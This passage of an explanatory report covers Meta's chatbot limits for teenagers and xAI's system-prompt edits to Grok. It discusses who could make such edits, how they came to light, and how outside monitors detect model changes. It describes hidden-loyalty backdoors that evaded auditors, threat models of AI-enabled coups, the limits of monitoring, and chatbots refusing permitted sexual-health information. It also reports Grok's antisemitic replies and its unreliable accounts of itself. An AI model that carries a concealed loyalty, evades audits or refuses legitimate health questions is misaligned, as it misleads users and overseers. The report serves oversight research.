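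They also banned "advice or opinion about sexual health", including puberty, menstruation, contraception, consent, abstinence and HIV prevention. A chatbot could not encourage a teenager to use condoms or menstrual products, though only a few weeks earlier Meta's standards had allowed it to flirt with a 15-year-old. It could not take a position for or against abortion, help a user obtain one, or say where to get one. The rules gave a referral to Planned Parenthood, a network of reproductive health clinics, as an example of a forbidden answer.

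Meta's spokesperson said that the chatbots "provide factual information on sexual health but refrain from offering advice or opinions". The written rule can be read this way, since explaining how the menstrual cycle works isn't advice. Facts and advice are harder to separate when the topic is preventing infections. A chatbot could say that condoms reduce the risk and still obey the rule, but a cautious contractor might mark the reply as advice.

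In practice, the chatbot seems to have been stricter than its rules. When a Mother Jones reporter in New York tested it with an account that imitated a young user's, it declined to discuss menstruation, contraception or abortion, even though teenagers in New York can legally get an abortion without their parents' consent. One reporter's tests don't show how often teenagers encountered such refusals, but they contradict Meta's assurance that factual information was available.

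Some of the tests also suggest how Meta enforced the rules. When asked whether it endorsed abortion, the chatbot began what looked like a thorough answer about the law, then erased it within seconds and wrote that it couldn't help "right now". A model doesn't normally delete its own text, so an output filter probably checked the answer as it appeared and replaced it. If so, the refusal came from separate software rather than from the model's training. A filter that reacts to the subject of abortion would also block facts that the written rules allow, which could explain why the chatbot was stricter than the document.

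The restrictions may have affected adults too. Martha Dimitratou, who heads the advocacy group Repro Uncensored, tested the chatbot through WhatsApp in Brussels, where abortion is legal, and it refused to discuss it. Mother Jones suggests that the policy for minors may have been applied to adults by accident. Other explanations are possible, such as a separate rule for Belgium or a mistake about her age.

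Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw a political motive. He pointed out that Meta was willing to refer teenagers to help for eating disorders but refused to mention Planned Parenthood. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applied only to the federal government's own use of AI, but Hoffman-Andrews thought Meta was accommodating conservative policy in its consumer products as well.

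His contrast is real, but the rules Mother Jones quotes don't include reasons. They forbade judgments against abortion as well as for it, and they covered puberty and menstrual products, which are much less divisive. Meta had just gone through a scandal over chatbots, children and sex. The simplest explanation is that it tried to keep its chatbots away from anything that could lead to another scandal. Politics may also have made it cautious about abortion.

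### An unannounced restriction

The public learned about the ban on abortion advice, as it had about the permission for romance, from an internal document that reached a reporter. In October 2025, Meta did publish an account of its protections for teenagers, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, by Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote that AI characters wouldn't encourage self-harm or disordered eating and that those available to teenagers would avoid romance. Their list doesn't mention contraception or abortion.

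They also said the chatbots shouldn't give teenagers answers that would be out of place in a film suitable for ages 13 and up. A parent could hardly have worked out the actual rules from this, because films rated PG-13 in the United States include *Juno*, a 2007 comedy about a pregnant 16-year-old who visits an abortion clinic.

Restrictions of this kind can be harder to discover than permissions. A parent who finds a romantic conversation on a child's phone can photograph it and show it to a reporter, but a teenager who reads that the chatbot can't help "right now" may assume the fault is temporary and look elsewhere. If Meta had published the rules, doctors and parents could have objected to the ban on recommending condoms before it took effect.

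### Teenagers lose the AI characters

Mosseri and Wang promised to let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their children discussed with AI. The first controls were due on Instagram in early 2026. Meta was offering part of what its employees said Zuckerberg had rejected 19 months earlier, in March 2024.

On January 23, 2026, Meta changed course and said it would "temporarily" stop teenagers from using AI characters in any of its apps. The block would begin in the following weeks and apply worldwide, both to users who had entered a teenager's birthday and to users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being younger, based on its age prediction software. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

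Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the promised parental controls to apply to that version. This is a reasonable way to avoid building the controls twice. Oreskovic (2026) noted in Fortune that Meta made the announcement quietly, in an update to the October post, days before the New Mexico trial. The filing with the staff messages became public the following Monday. Meta may have wanted to be able to tell a jury that teenagers no longer had access, though nothing published so far confirms this.

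*Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Mosseri and Wang had said in October that teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters devoted to those subjects, so the topics don't explain why Meta had to withdraw the existing characters. Meta may have doubted that they kept to their subjects, or it may have wanted the parental controls in place first.

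### Access and controls in late 2026

By mid-November 2026, Meta had not announced the characters' return for teenagers. In April, The American Bazaar (2026) wrote that Meta's plans to let parents block or turn off characters had "shifted" after the pause. The company concentrated on controls for the assistant instead.

The first of these appeared that month. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a page that shows parents the topics their teenager has asked the assistant about in the past seven days. Parents see broad topics, such as "Health and Wellbeing", and categories within them, such as mental health. A topic appears even if the assistant refused to answer. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the page shows at most ten topics at a time and never shows the messages. Parents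 therefore can't see whether the assistant gave a good answer, a false one or no answer at all.

In July, Meta added alerts for parents whose teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags such conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta notifies the parents. According to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta also extended a setting called Limited Content to the assistant, which refuses a broader range of requests when the setting is on. The announcement doesn't list the additional subjects, so parents can't tell from it whether the setting blocks more health information.

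In October, Meta brought the supervision tools to its separate Meta AI app, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the extension as global.

| What parents can do | What Meta promised | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off all chats with AI characters | Announced in October 2025 | Waiting for the new characters |
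| Block particular characters | Announced in October 2025 | Waiting for the new characters |
| See the topics of conversations | Announced in October 2025 for characters and the assistant | Available for the assistant since April, and in the Meta AI app since October |
| Choose stricter limits on answers | Limited Content, at first for Instagram | Extended to the assistant in July and to the Meta AI app in October |
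| Get alerts about suicide or self-harm | Worldwide by the end of 2026 | Introduced in July in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada |
| Turn off the assistant | Not promised; Mosseri and Wang said it would remain available | Not among the controls that Meta has announced |

The last row comes closest to what staff had asked for in March 2024, a way for parents to turn off generative AI. Parents can limit their children's time in the apps, but the announcements don't include a way to turn off the assistant. The other tools work only for families that have set up supervision. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but its announcement doesn't give the number.

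The block on AI characters applies even if parents haven't set up supervision, but it depends on Meta knowing or guessing a user's age. On November 9, the company said it would expand its age estimation worldwide and move millions more teenagers on Instagram into its restricted Teen Accounts, including some who had registered as adults, according to CNA's *Meta expands AI age checks for Instagram teens as lawsuits mount*. This should also keep more teenagers away from the characters. Adults can still use them, and so can a 15-year-old who entered a false birthday if the software takes them for an adult.

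## How few people did each change require?

One person acting alone may have made Grok bring up South Africa in reply to almost anything in May 2025. At least three groups of Meta staff approved the company's content standards. Musk and Zuckerberg apparently needed only to tell their employees what they wanted. Code review can stop an employee who acts alone, but it does little against a chief executive's order or a committee's decision. Several researchers argue that controlling a widely used model's instructions is a form of power, and the events at xAI and Meta support only some steps of their argument.

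### Who had to agree

In this table, "unknown" means that the company hasn't disclosed the answer and that no document or witness has supplied it.

| Decision | Who made it | Whose agreement it needed | Who could have stopped it | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | An unnamed xAI employee | A code reviewer's at most | The reviewers, who missed it | Likely; a cofounder described it within a day but showed no records |
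| Grok brings up South Africa, May 2025 | Unknown person with access to the prompt | Nobody's, according to xAI | Unknown; xAI never explained how the edit bypassed review | The edit is certain; only xAI vouches for the bypass |
| New lines on media bias and political incorrectness, July 2025 | xAI; the writer is unknown | Probably Musk's | Musk; anyone else is unknown | xAI published the lines; Musk's part is an inference from his posts |
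| Retired instructions return, July 2025 | Unknown engineers, by accident | Unknown | Possibly a reviewer or tester | Only xAI's account, though the timing fits |
| New answer on the greatest threat to Western civilization, 2025 | Unknown staff, after Musk promised a fix | Musk's | Musk; anyone else is unknown | His wish is certain; the method is unknown |
| No parental controls for Meta's chatbots, early 2024 | Managers of generative AI, citing Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg's | Zuckerberg; staff who wanted the controls could not | Probable, but second-hand |
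| Romance with minors in Meta's content standards | Unknown authors | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | Probably any of those groups, or Zuckerberg | Meta's document records the approval; whether they read these entries is unknown |

xAI has never disclosed how many employees could edit Grok's live prompt, and the number matters a great deal. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5% chance of making a harmful edit in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^N, which is about 2.5% for five people and 63% for 200. The 0.5% is invented, but the formula shows why companies restrict access. Restricting it has a cost, though. A company that cuts the list to five people is much safer from a rogue employee, and its chief executive then has only five people to persuade or replace.

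An anonymous former employee's account suggests that xAI did not restrict changes much. He said in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The article doesn't specify which months he meant or whether he was talking about prompts. If his description covers prompts in the spring of 2025, the person who made the May edit may have bypassed a review that colleagues routinely ignored, though xAI could still truthfully have called this a violation of its policies.

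Another former employee told Field that xAI made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. If so, many people knew about each decision, but it's doubtful that any of them could veto it.

Changing a chatbot through training takes more people than editing its prompt. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes a team of hundreds of experts who train Grok on subjects from finance to science. One manager runs the team, so a single person could still order a change. But unlike someone editing the prompt, a manager who wanted a political slant would have to explain it to many of those experts, and any of them could object, misapply the guideline or show it to a reporter.

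### What a second reviewer can stop

Code review works best against an employee who acts alone, provided that the software enforces it and the reviewer reads prompts as carefully as code. Enforced review would have required a second person to see the South Africa instruction on May 14 before it reached the @grok bot. Even a reviewer who sympathized with the instruction might have asked whether it should apply to questions about baseball. But the reviewers in February apparently missed the new line, and a reviewer who also wants to protect the boss may approve such a line.

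Review might also have caught the July accident, though this is less certain. Reviewers see the lines that a change adds or removes. If the retired instructions were still elsewhere in xAI's code, the update may only have changed how the software reached them, and the reviewer would not have seen the wording about offending people. At Marlow Cycles, the invented bicycle shop, such a change might replace one folder name with another.

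A test that prints the complete text sent to the model before and after the update would have exposed the extra lines, but a reviewer might not have found them alarming. An instruction like "keep it engaging" doesn't look likely to make a chatbot praise Hitler, and xAI had to run experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, according to the statement that Engadget quotes.

When the chief executive wants a change, the reviewer works for him. "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," one of Field's sources said. The source may have been bitter, and nobody has described a reviewer at xAI who was punished for refusing one of Musk's changes. Devin Kim's claim that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns is consistent with that account, but no court has tested it yet. The problem extends beyond Musk. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on tampering with AI models, notes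 that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls. An executive with that authority doesn't need to persuade the reviewer, but review would still force him to involve a second person, who could later testify.

Adding one more reviewer to a committee that already has several achieves little. Suppose four people each have an even chance of noticing a bad passage. If they all read the document independently, all four will miss the passage only about 6% of the time. If three of them sign because they trust the fourth to have read it, the passage will be missed 50% of the time. This could have happened with Meta's 200-page document. And if all four consider romance with teenagers acceptable, as some of Meta's staff apparently did, adding more signatures won't help.

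People who confuse these routes may recommend the wrong safeguard. Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal published by the research organization GovAI, attributes Grok's antisemitic replies in July to an unauthorized change to the system prompt. xAI accused nobody and described an accident in which a software update attached old text to the prompt. Chan also notes that xAI's risk management framework of August 20, 2025 doesn't describe any measures against unauthorized prompt changes. That was a serious omission after the May edit, but such measures wouldn't have prevented the kind of accident xAI described in July.

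### Instructions as a form of power

A chatbot's owner can slant its answers to every user by having one person type a sentence. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs editors and reporters to go along with it, and any of them can resign or complain in public. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) cites research which found that models' political answers tend to influence users.

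Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this reasoning much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems become able to do those people's work, a leader no longer needs their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

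- A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, so that they seem to serve their users and the law but advance one person's interests when it counts.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to its successors, because AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If the government or the army then used those systems, the person they were loyal to could control them without recruiting any soldiers.

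*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely available model, to favor a particular person or group under specific conditions. In at least some of the tests, auditors who could only question the models couldn't tell them from unaltered ones. These loyalties were narrow, and it's harder to build a model that works out how best to serve someone in any situation. But the experiment suggests that a company's customers can't rely on questioning a model to find out whether it has a hidden loyalty.

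### Which steps the episodes support

The evidence is strongest that very few people can change what a widely used chatbot tells the public. xAI confirmed this twice, in February and May 2025. The episodes also support the claim that objections inside a company don't reliably restrain its leader. The evidence for this is better at Meta, where staff put their objections in writing, than at xAI, where it comes mainly from anonymous former employees and Musk's own posts.

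These cases offer much less support for the idea of a hidden loyalty. Outsiders could read some of xAI's instructions, and any engineer with access could read and delete the unpublished ones, which were also ordinary sentences. A loyalty trained into the model weights would be hidden from users and from most of the company. *AI Integrity* lists both hidden loyalties and systematic ideological bias among the attacks that are harder to carry out. xAI shifted Grok's politics in July 2025 with a few published lines, but this was easy because it used the prompt. It doesn't show how hard it would be to do the same thing invisibly through training.

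Grok 4's searches for Musk's views come closest to a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses them to illustrate how a model might favor someone without disclosing it, whether or not anybody intended this. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Grok 4 inferred whose opinion to look for, whereas the February instruction named the sources to ignore. However, users found out because they could see the searches, and Grok 4 only adopted an opinion, without taking any action on Musk's behalf.

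The events at xAI and Meta don't test the remaining steps. Grok wrote posts and Meta's chatbots talked with users, but they didn't replace officials or soldiers whose refusal might have stopped a leader. There is also no evidence that either company's models passed a loyalty on to later ones. The episodes are therefore good evidence about how AI companies make decisions, but not evidence that a coup of this kind is near or even feasible.

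### Who should control the rules?

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for its models, binds almost everyone except OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority and that neither users nor outside developers can override the hard rules, which OpenAI writes. After an earlier revision placed all the rules inside this hierarchy, Mowshowitz observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever was at the platform level, OpenAI's own level, could change the others.

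McMullan and Frazier call such documents AI constitutions. Unlike a country's constitution, they don't come from a democratic process, and no independent court settles disputes about what they mean. Developers use these documents to generate training examples and to judge the results, so one edit can affect much of what a future model learns.

McMullan and Frazier are mostly worried about letting elected governments write the rules. They think a law that dictated a model's political values would probably violate the First Amendment, but one that required companies to publish their rules probably wouldn't.

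Other proposals also leave the rules with the company but let more people check them. Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow the published rules and to describe how they ensure this, such as whether a particular employee is responsible and whether staff can report serious violations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) favors sending evidence about insider threats to regulators confidentially, because public details could help a malicious employee. It also notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid models from helping anyone seize power, and oversight by several independent parties.

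Publishing the rules would probably have done the most good at Meta, since it's hard to imagine the company publishing one that let a chatbot admire an eight-year-old's body. It would have done little about xAI's July lines, which the company posted itself. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* points out that records of who changed a prompt, when and why can expose gaps between what a company promises and what it does, though it considers their contribution limited. Such records might identify the person who made the May edit, but they wouldn't have kept Musk from ordering a different answer by morning.

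An outsider who could veto a change could have done that, and so could a board that was truly independent of the chief executive. But an outsider who can veto changes to a chatbot's politics would also have a lot of power, particularly if the government appoints them.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Companies need to change their products quickly. Platformer reports that Claude's 17,000-word system prompt contained many "hotfixes", short additions that correct problems found after release. One stated that Trump was president, which Claude might not have known because its training data ended in October 2024. A correction that simple shouldn't have to wait for a committee. Musk gave a similar reason for restructuring xAI in early 2026, which he said would "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

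This is a good argument against slow approval, but not against a second reader. A colleague can read one added sentence in minutes, and a company could publish an emergency edit first and review it the same day. The need for speed also explains little about the changes that caused the scandals. The instruction about South Africa, added to Grok at three in the morning, wasn't urgent, and Meta's staff had months to reconsider what they had written about children.

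Defenders of the companies can also point out that owners and editors have always set editorial policy. American law strongly protects this freedom. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized. McMullan and Frazier think the same principle would protect a company against a government that tried to insert its own views into an AI constitution. Musk has as much right to a conservative chatbot as a publisher has to a conservative newspaper.

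That right protects Musk from the government, but people can still criticize him. The comparison with newspapers suits openly stated policies better than hidden ones. McMullan and Frazier base their argument partly on identifiable people writing an AI constitution and the company publishing it under its own name for the public to argue over. By that reasoning, Meta's confidential standards have a weaker claim, and xAI's May edit hardly has one, since the company itself disowned it. The writer Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, accepted the comparison but argued that people should be as suspicious of an AI its makers can steer as they are of "any newspaper or cable channel". They can only do so if they know that somebody is steering it, and xAI was advertising political neutrality.

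Prompt edits also leave the model itself unchanged and are easy to reverse. Nolan reported that after users exposed the February instruction, Babuschkin told critics that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since the prompt was open enough for an outsider to find the line, and xAI removed it. But a quick deletion depends on someone noticing the line, and it doesn't correct the answers people have already read. It also isn't a remedy for Meta's standards, which worked through training.

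The crude edits failed. Most of the May replies didn't endorse the claim about South Africa, and about a third of the answers in the New York Times test moved in the direction Musk disliked. This should reassure anyone who fears that a billionaire could quietly control public opinion through a chatbot.

Yet the public knows about these edits largely because they were crude. An instruction that slightly softened Grok's answers about one of Musk's companies might have gone unnoticed, so the known cases can't show how often such edits succeed. Platformer predicted that later interventions would be subtler and more personalized, but neither a prediction nor a suspicion is evidence that hidden edits exist.

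The difficulty of steering a model is a safeguard that would disappear if developers overcame it, and they are working hard to do so for good reasons. According to McMullan and Frazier, Anthropic reports that training on its constitution improved its models' behavior and that the effect persisted through later training. A company that can reliably give a model its published values could use the same methods to give it undisclosed ones.

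## How did the changes come to light?

X users exposed the edits to Grok quickly because the chatbot printed its instructions on request or posted strange replies in public. Meta's internal rules and decisions became public much more slowly, through leaks and a lawsuit. No outside monitoring project is reported to have caught any of these changes first. A small edit on one subject could have gone undetected despite these channels, and finding it by asking the same question repeatedly could take thousands of answers.

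### Asking the chatbot

A language model receives its system prompt as text, so it can often copy that text into an answer. According to eWeek, a user asked Grok in February 2025 to list the instructions it followed when answering questions about who spread the most disinformation on X. The list included the order to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

xAI had made this easy. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", Babuschkin wrote in a post that Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025) reproduces, explaining that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. A company can also train or instruct a model to keep its prompt secret. In July 2025, Willison found that one version of Grok, Grok 4 Heavy, wouldn't reveal its own.

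Outsiders can get the exact wording of an edit by asking the chatbot to print its prompt, but only while the edit is live and only if the model complies. The February line was in the instructions for search results, so a user whose question didn't trigger a search might have missed it. A printed prompt also doesn't identify who wrote a line or show changes to the model weights, the content standards or the output filters.

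### Replies that everyone could see

In May, users noticed the problem without seeing the prompt. The @grok bot replies in public, so people who had asked about different things could compare their answers. Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that one user asked Grok to explain a peace message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so and then moved on to "Kill the Boer". One reply like this looks like a glitch, but dozens on the same subject suggest that somebody changed something.

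Readers of public replies can notice only what looks wrong to them, so they probably wouldn't have discovered the February instruction. Meta's chatbots talk to people in private, so a teenager one of them flirted with couldn't know it was doing the same with others. Public evidence can also disappear, as many of the South Africa replies did, which made users' screenshots important.

In July, xAI's staff noticed "undesired responses" on the morning after the update, according to the statement Willison quotes. The update stayed live until about 3 p.m., so xAI took at least three hours to stop it after noticing the problem. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by the end of that day, the Anti-Defamation League, an organization that fights antisemitism, had called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic".

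### Reporters' tests

Reporters can check whether a chatbot's strange behavior is real by trying to reproduce it. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that the broadcaster got similar responses about "white genocide" from Grok through several X accounts. This made it unlikely that the screenshots were fake or that one user's earlier messages had provoked the replies. The test worked because the edit was still live; by Thursday, Grok was calling the genocide claim debunked.

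Reporters can also test private products, as The Wall Street Journal did with Meta's chatbots. But they need to suspect something first, and a successful test doesn't show who or what caused the behavior. In September, The New York Times could reconstruct Grok's past answers because xAI had published the earlier prompts.

### Leaks and lawsuits

Meta's content standards became public because Reuters obtained a copy, which Willison (2025) describes as leaked. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so it is evidence of what the company decided and who approved it, but not of how often the chatbots flirted with children.

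A leak also requires someone with access who objects to a rule strongly enough to risk their job. If everyone who works with the rule considers it reasonable, it will probably stay secret, even if the public would be appalled by it.

After the Reuters stories, Senator Hawley sent Meta a letter telling it to preserve all relevant records and complaining that it had made "retractions only after this alarming content came to light". Such a letter creates pressure, but it isn't a subpoena. A court can force a company to hand over emails that it would never publish. New Mexico's case against Meta produced dated messages in which named employees objected to romantic chatbots. But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, can take years, and can't recover a decision that nobody wrote down.

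### How long it took

| Change | Who exposed it | Channel | Time from change to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Wyatt Walls and other X users | Grok printed its instructions | Unknown, probably less than a week |
| Grok brings up South Africa, May 2025 | X users; CNBC repeated the behavior | Public replies | About 6 to 15 hours |
| Retired instructions return, July 2025 | X users and xAI's staff | Public replies | At most 13 hours until xAI noticed |
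| Meta's standards permit romance with minors | Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, August 2025 | Leaked document | Unknown, between a few weeks and almost two years |
| Meta's chatbots may not advise teenagers on sexual health, September 2025 | Mother Jones, 2026 | Leaked document | At least three months |
| Meta's managers reject parental controls, by March 2024 | New Mexico's attorney general, January 2026 | Court filing | About 22 months or more |

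The February estimate assumes that the employee was reacting to complaints about Grok 3, which xAI had released that week. For May, CNBC reports that users noticed on Wednesday afternoon but doesn't give a time zone, and that uncertainty accounts for most of the range. xAI's explanation came less than 43 hours after the edit, since Bloomberg Law was reporting it by 9:50 p.m. California time on Thursday.

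Prompt edits came to light in hours or days, while Meta's decisions often took months or years. This is partly because the @grok bot replies in public. The same edit in a private companion chatbot might have lasted much longer.

### Grok as a witness

In May, many people asked Grok what had happened, and its answers conflicted. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have been "instructed" to address white genocide, but on Thursday it told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed" to promote such ideas. It told Nolan and Smith that its creators at xAI had directed it to accept the white genocide claim as real. When Business Insider asked, it blamed "incorrectly weighted" training data, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Sparks Uproar After Bizarre 'White Genocide' Rants* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentioned only the denial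 to CNBC, so its readers and Fortune's got opposite impressions of what Grok had said about itself.

A model can copy an instruction from its prompt, but it can just as easily generate a plausible one that never existed, and a user can't tell the two apart. It also has no record of what its prompt said the day before. If xAI had removed the edit by Thursday, an answer from Grok that it had no such instruction would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the instruction was there on Wednesday.

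The same problem affects Grok's confession to Fortune. Grok told Nolan and Smith that the issue had "since been addressed" and that many of the replies were gone. If so, the instruction was probably no longer in its prompt, and Grok must have based its explanation on something else.

Grok may have used what people were saying online. Its Wednesday answer to CNBC cited posts by X users and news reports about its odd behavior, and named Musk's influence as the likely source. Journalists were asking Grok for inside information, but it was at least partly repeating public speculation. Grok 4 later did something similar when it searched the web for its own surname.

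This makes apparent confirmation weaker evidence. Fast Company (2025) quoted a public reply in which Grok said it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. Fortune received a reply with nearly the same wording. The replies could match because Grok was repeating a hidden prompt or because it was drawing on the same viral post both times. CNBC also asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to discuss "white genocide" specifically, and chatbots tend to agree with what a question suggests.

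The February text was also weak evidence at first, because a chatbot had written it about itself, but it became credible when Babuschkin confirmed it. In May, xAI confirmed the edit but not its wording, so Grok's claim that there had been an instruction was correct, but its account of the wording may not have been.

Outsiders can still get some evidence without a company's help. If several people extract exactly the same long passage from a chatbot in separate conversations, before anyone has posted it, the passage is unlikely to be made up. A chatbot's statement about its instructions can be a good lead for a reporter, but on its own it is weak evidence of what they say and even weaker evidence of who wrote them.

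### What it would take to find a quiet edit

Every change in the table was conspicuous, was in a prompt that users could extract, or was in records revealed by a leak or a lawsuit. A quiet change to a private product would not come to light in any of these ways.

Even a large fault can go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that technical errors at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the errors affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they remained undetected for weeks. They were unintentional and had no political slant that might have angered users.

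Suppose, hypothetically, that someone edits a chatbot's prompt to make it slightly kinder to one carmaker. Before the edit, it describes the company's cars as safe in 50% of its answers to a certain question. Afterwards it does so in 55%. No single answer looks suspicious, so a tester has to compare the shares. If p₁ is the share before the edit and p₂ the share after it, the number of answers needed in each period is approximately

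n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. The tester needs that many answers before the edit and again after it, 3,120 in total.

An edit may also be live only briefly. The last column shows how fast the tester would have to work if the edit lasted 16 hours, as xAI's July update did.

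| Shift from a starting share of 50% | Answers needed in each period | Questions per hour during a 16-hour edit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90 | 6 |
| 10 points | 380 | 24 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 98 |
| 3 points | 4,350 | 272 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 613 |

By comparison, if half of Grok's replies had mentioned South Africa during the May incident, a user asking five questions on other topics would have had a 97% chance of getting at least one such reply.

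The calculation assumes that every answer comes from a new conversation, that the question is always worded the same way, and that the tester sorts the answers without mistakes. If the sorting is wrong at random in 10% of cases, a shift of five points looks like four, and the number of answers needed rises to about 2,440 per period. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as a safety recall in the news, changes the answers.

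Small changes to a test can also affect its results. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' scores from day to day. Every model's scores jumped when the order of the items in the prompt changed. A tester who rearranged a questionnaire between two rounds could easily mistake this effect for the result of an edit made at the company.

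The least realistic assumption is that the tester picked the right topic and collected the first 1,560 answers before anyone had a reason to be suspicious. A tester watching 100 topics would also need a stricter threshold to limit false alarms across 100 comparisons, which raises the number to about 3,700 answers per topic, or 370,000 per round. Collecting that many would require a program using an API, because a person could not type that many questions into an app.

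These numbers are for a crude count of one kind of answer. A test that uses the whole text, like Kröger and Barkett's, gets more information from each answer and might need far fewer answers, but it would still need some from before the change.

### Monitoring from outside

Continuous monitoring solves that problem by collecting answers before anyone suspects a change. The cheapest method tracks probabilities rather than the wording of the answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. If the company alters the model, the probabilities shift, even for a meaningless question.

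Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) used this to monitor 189 endpoints (access points to particular models) at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested a single piece of text. They compared the average log probabilities in successive sets of 24 responses. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and large in absolute terms.

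The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. One was in xAI's Grok 4, and none were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. Thirty-four involved models whose weights anyone can download, so customers might have expected them to stay the same. Monitoring an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices they assumed, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

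The researchers could not verify the 37 changes. In June and July 2025, they had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Fireworks AI and xAI didn't respond, although xAI had promised more transparency weeks earlier.

The method detects that something changed but not what, so new computer hardware can trigger the same alert as a political instruction. Chauvin and colleagues measured its sensitivity on models whose weights they had altered, but a new system prompt should also shift the probabilities it tracks. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned those probabilities.

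The method's main limitation for the events at xAI is that it monitors APIs. The May edit changed the @grok bot's own prompt, so hourly API checks would probably have shown nothing unusual on May 14.

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) found a gap between Grok's web version and its API. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an argument for ethnic nationalism, which mainstream evolutionary biologists reject, from 0 to 100. Between October 27 and November 3, 2025, Grok's web version gave scores from 10 to 92. Between November 8 and 11, all its scores were between 70 and 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 in both periods.

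xAI documented no change, but on November 7 Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. The timing makes the update a plausible cause, and the steady API scores suggest that the underlying model was the same. Neither shows that anyone meant to make Grok more favorable to the argument. Scarso and colleagues typed the web questions by hand and noticed the change because they happened to be testing that subject at the time. It was also far larger than the shift in the carmaker example.

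Researchers who track chatbots' answers over time can find sudden changes that nobody can explain. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) traced one sudden change in GPT-4o's answers to a new version of the model. A second change, on September 3, 2024, affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and no known update accounted for it. The two companies are unlikely to have made the same edit on the same day, so the cause may have been in the test itself.

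Newer methods work without the probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for short inputs on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in two ways, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which beginning is more likely. They tried this on 131 endpoints. The method requires control over how randomly the model chooses its words, which an API often allows but the @grok bot doesn't.

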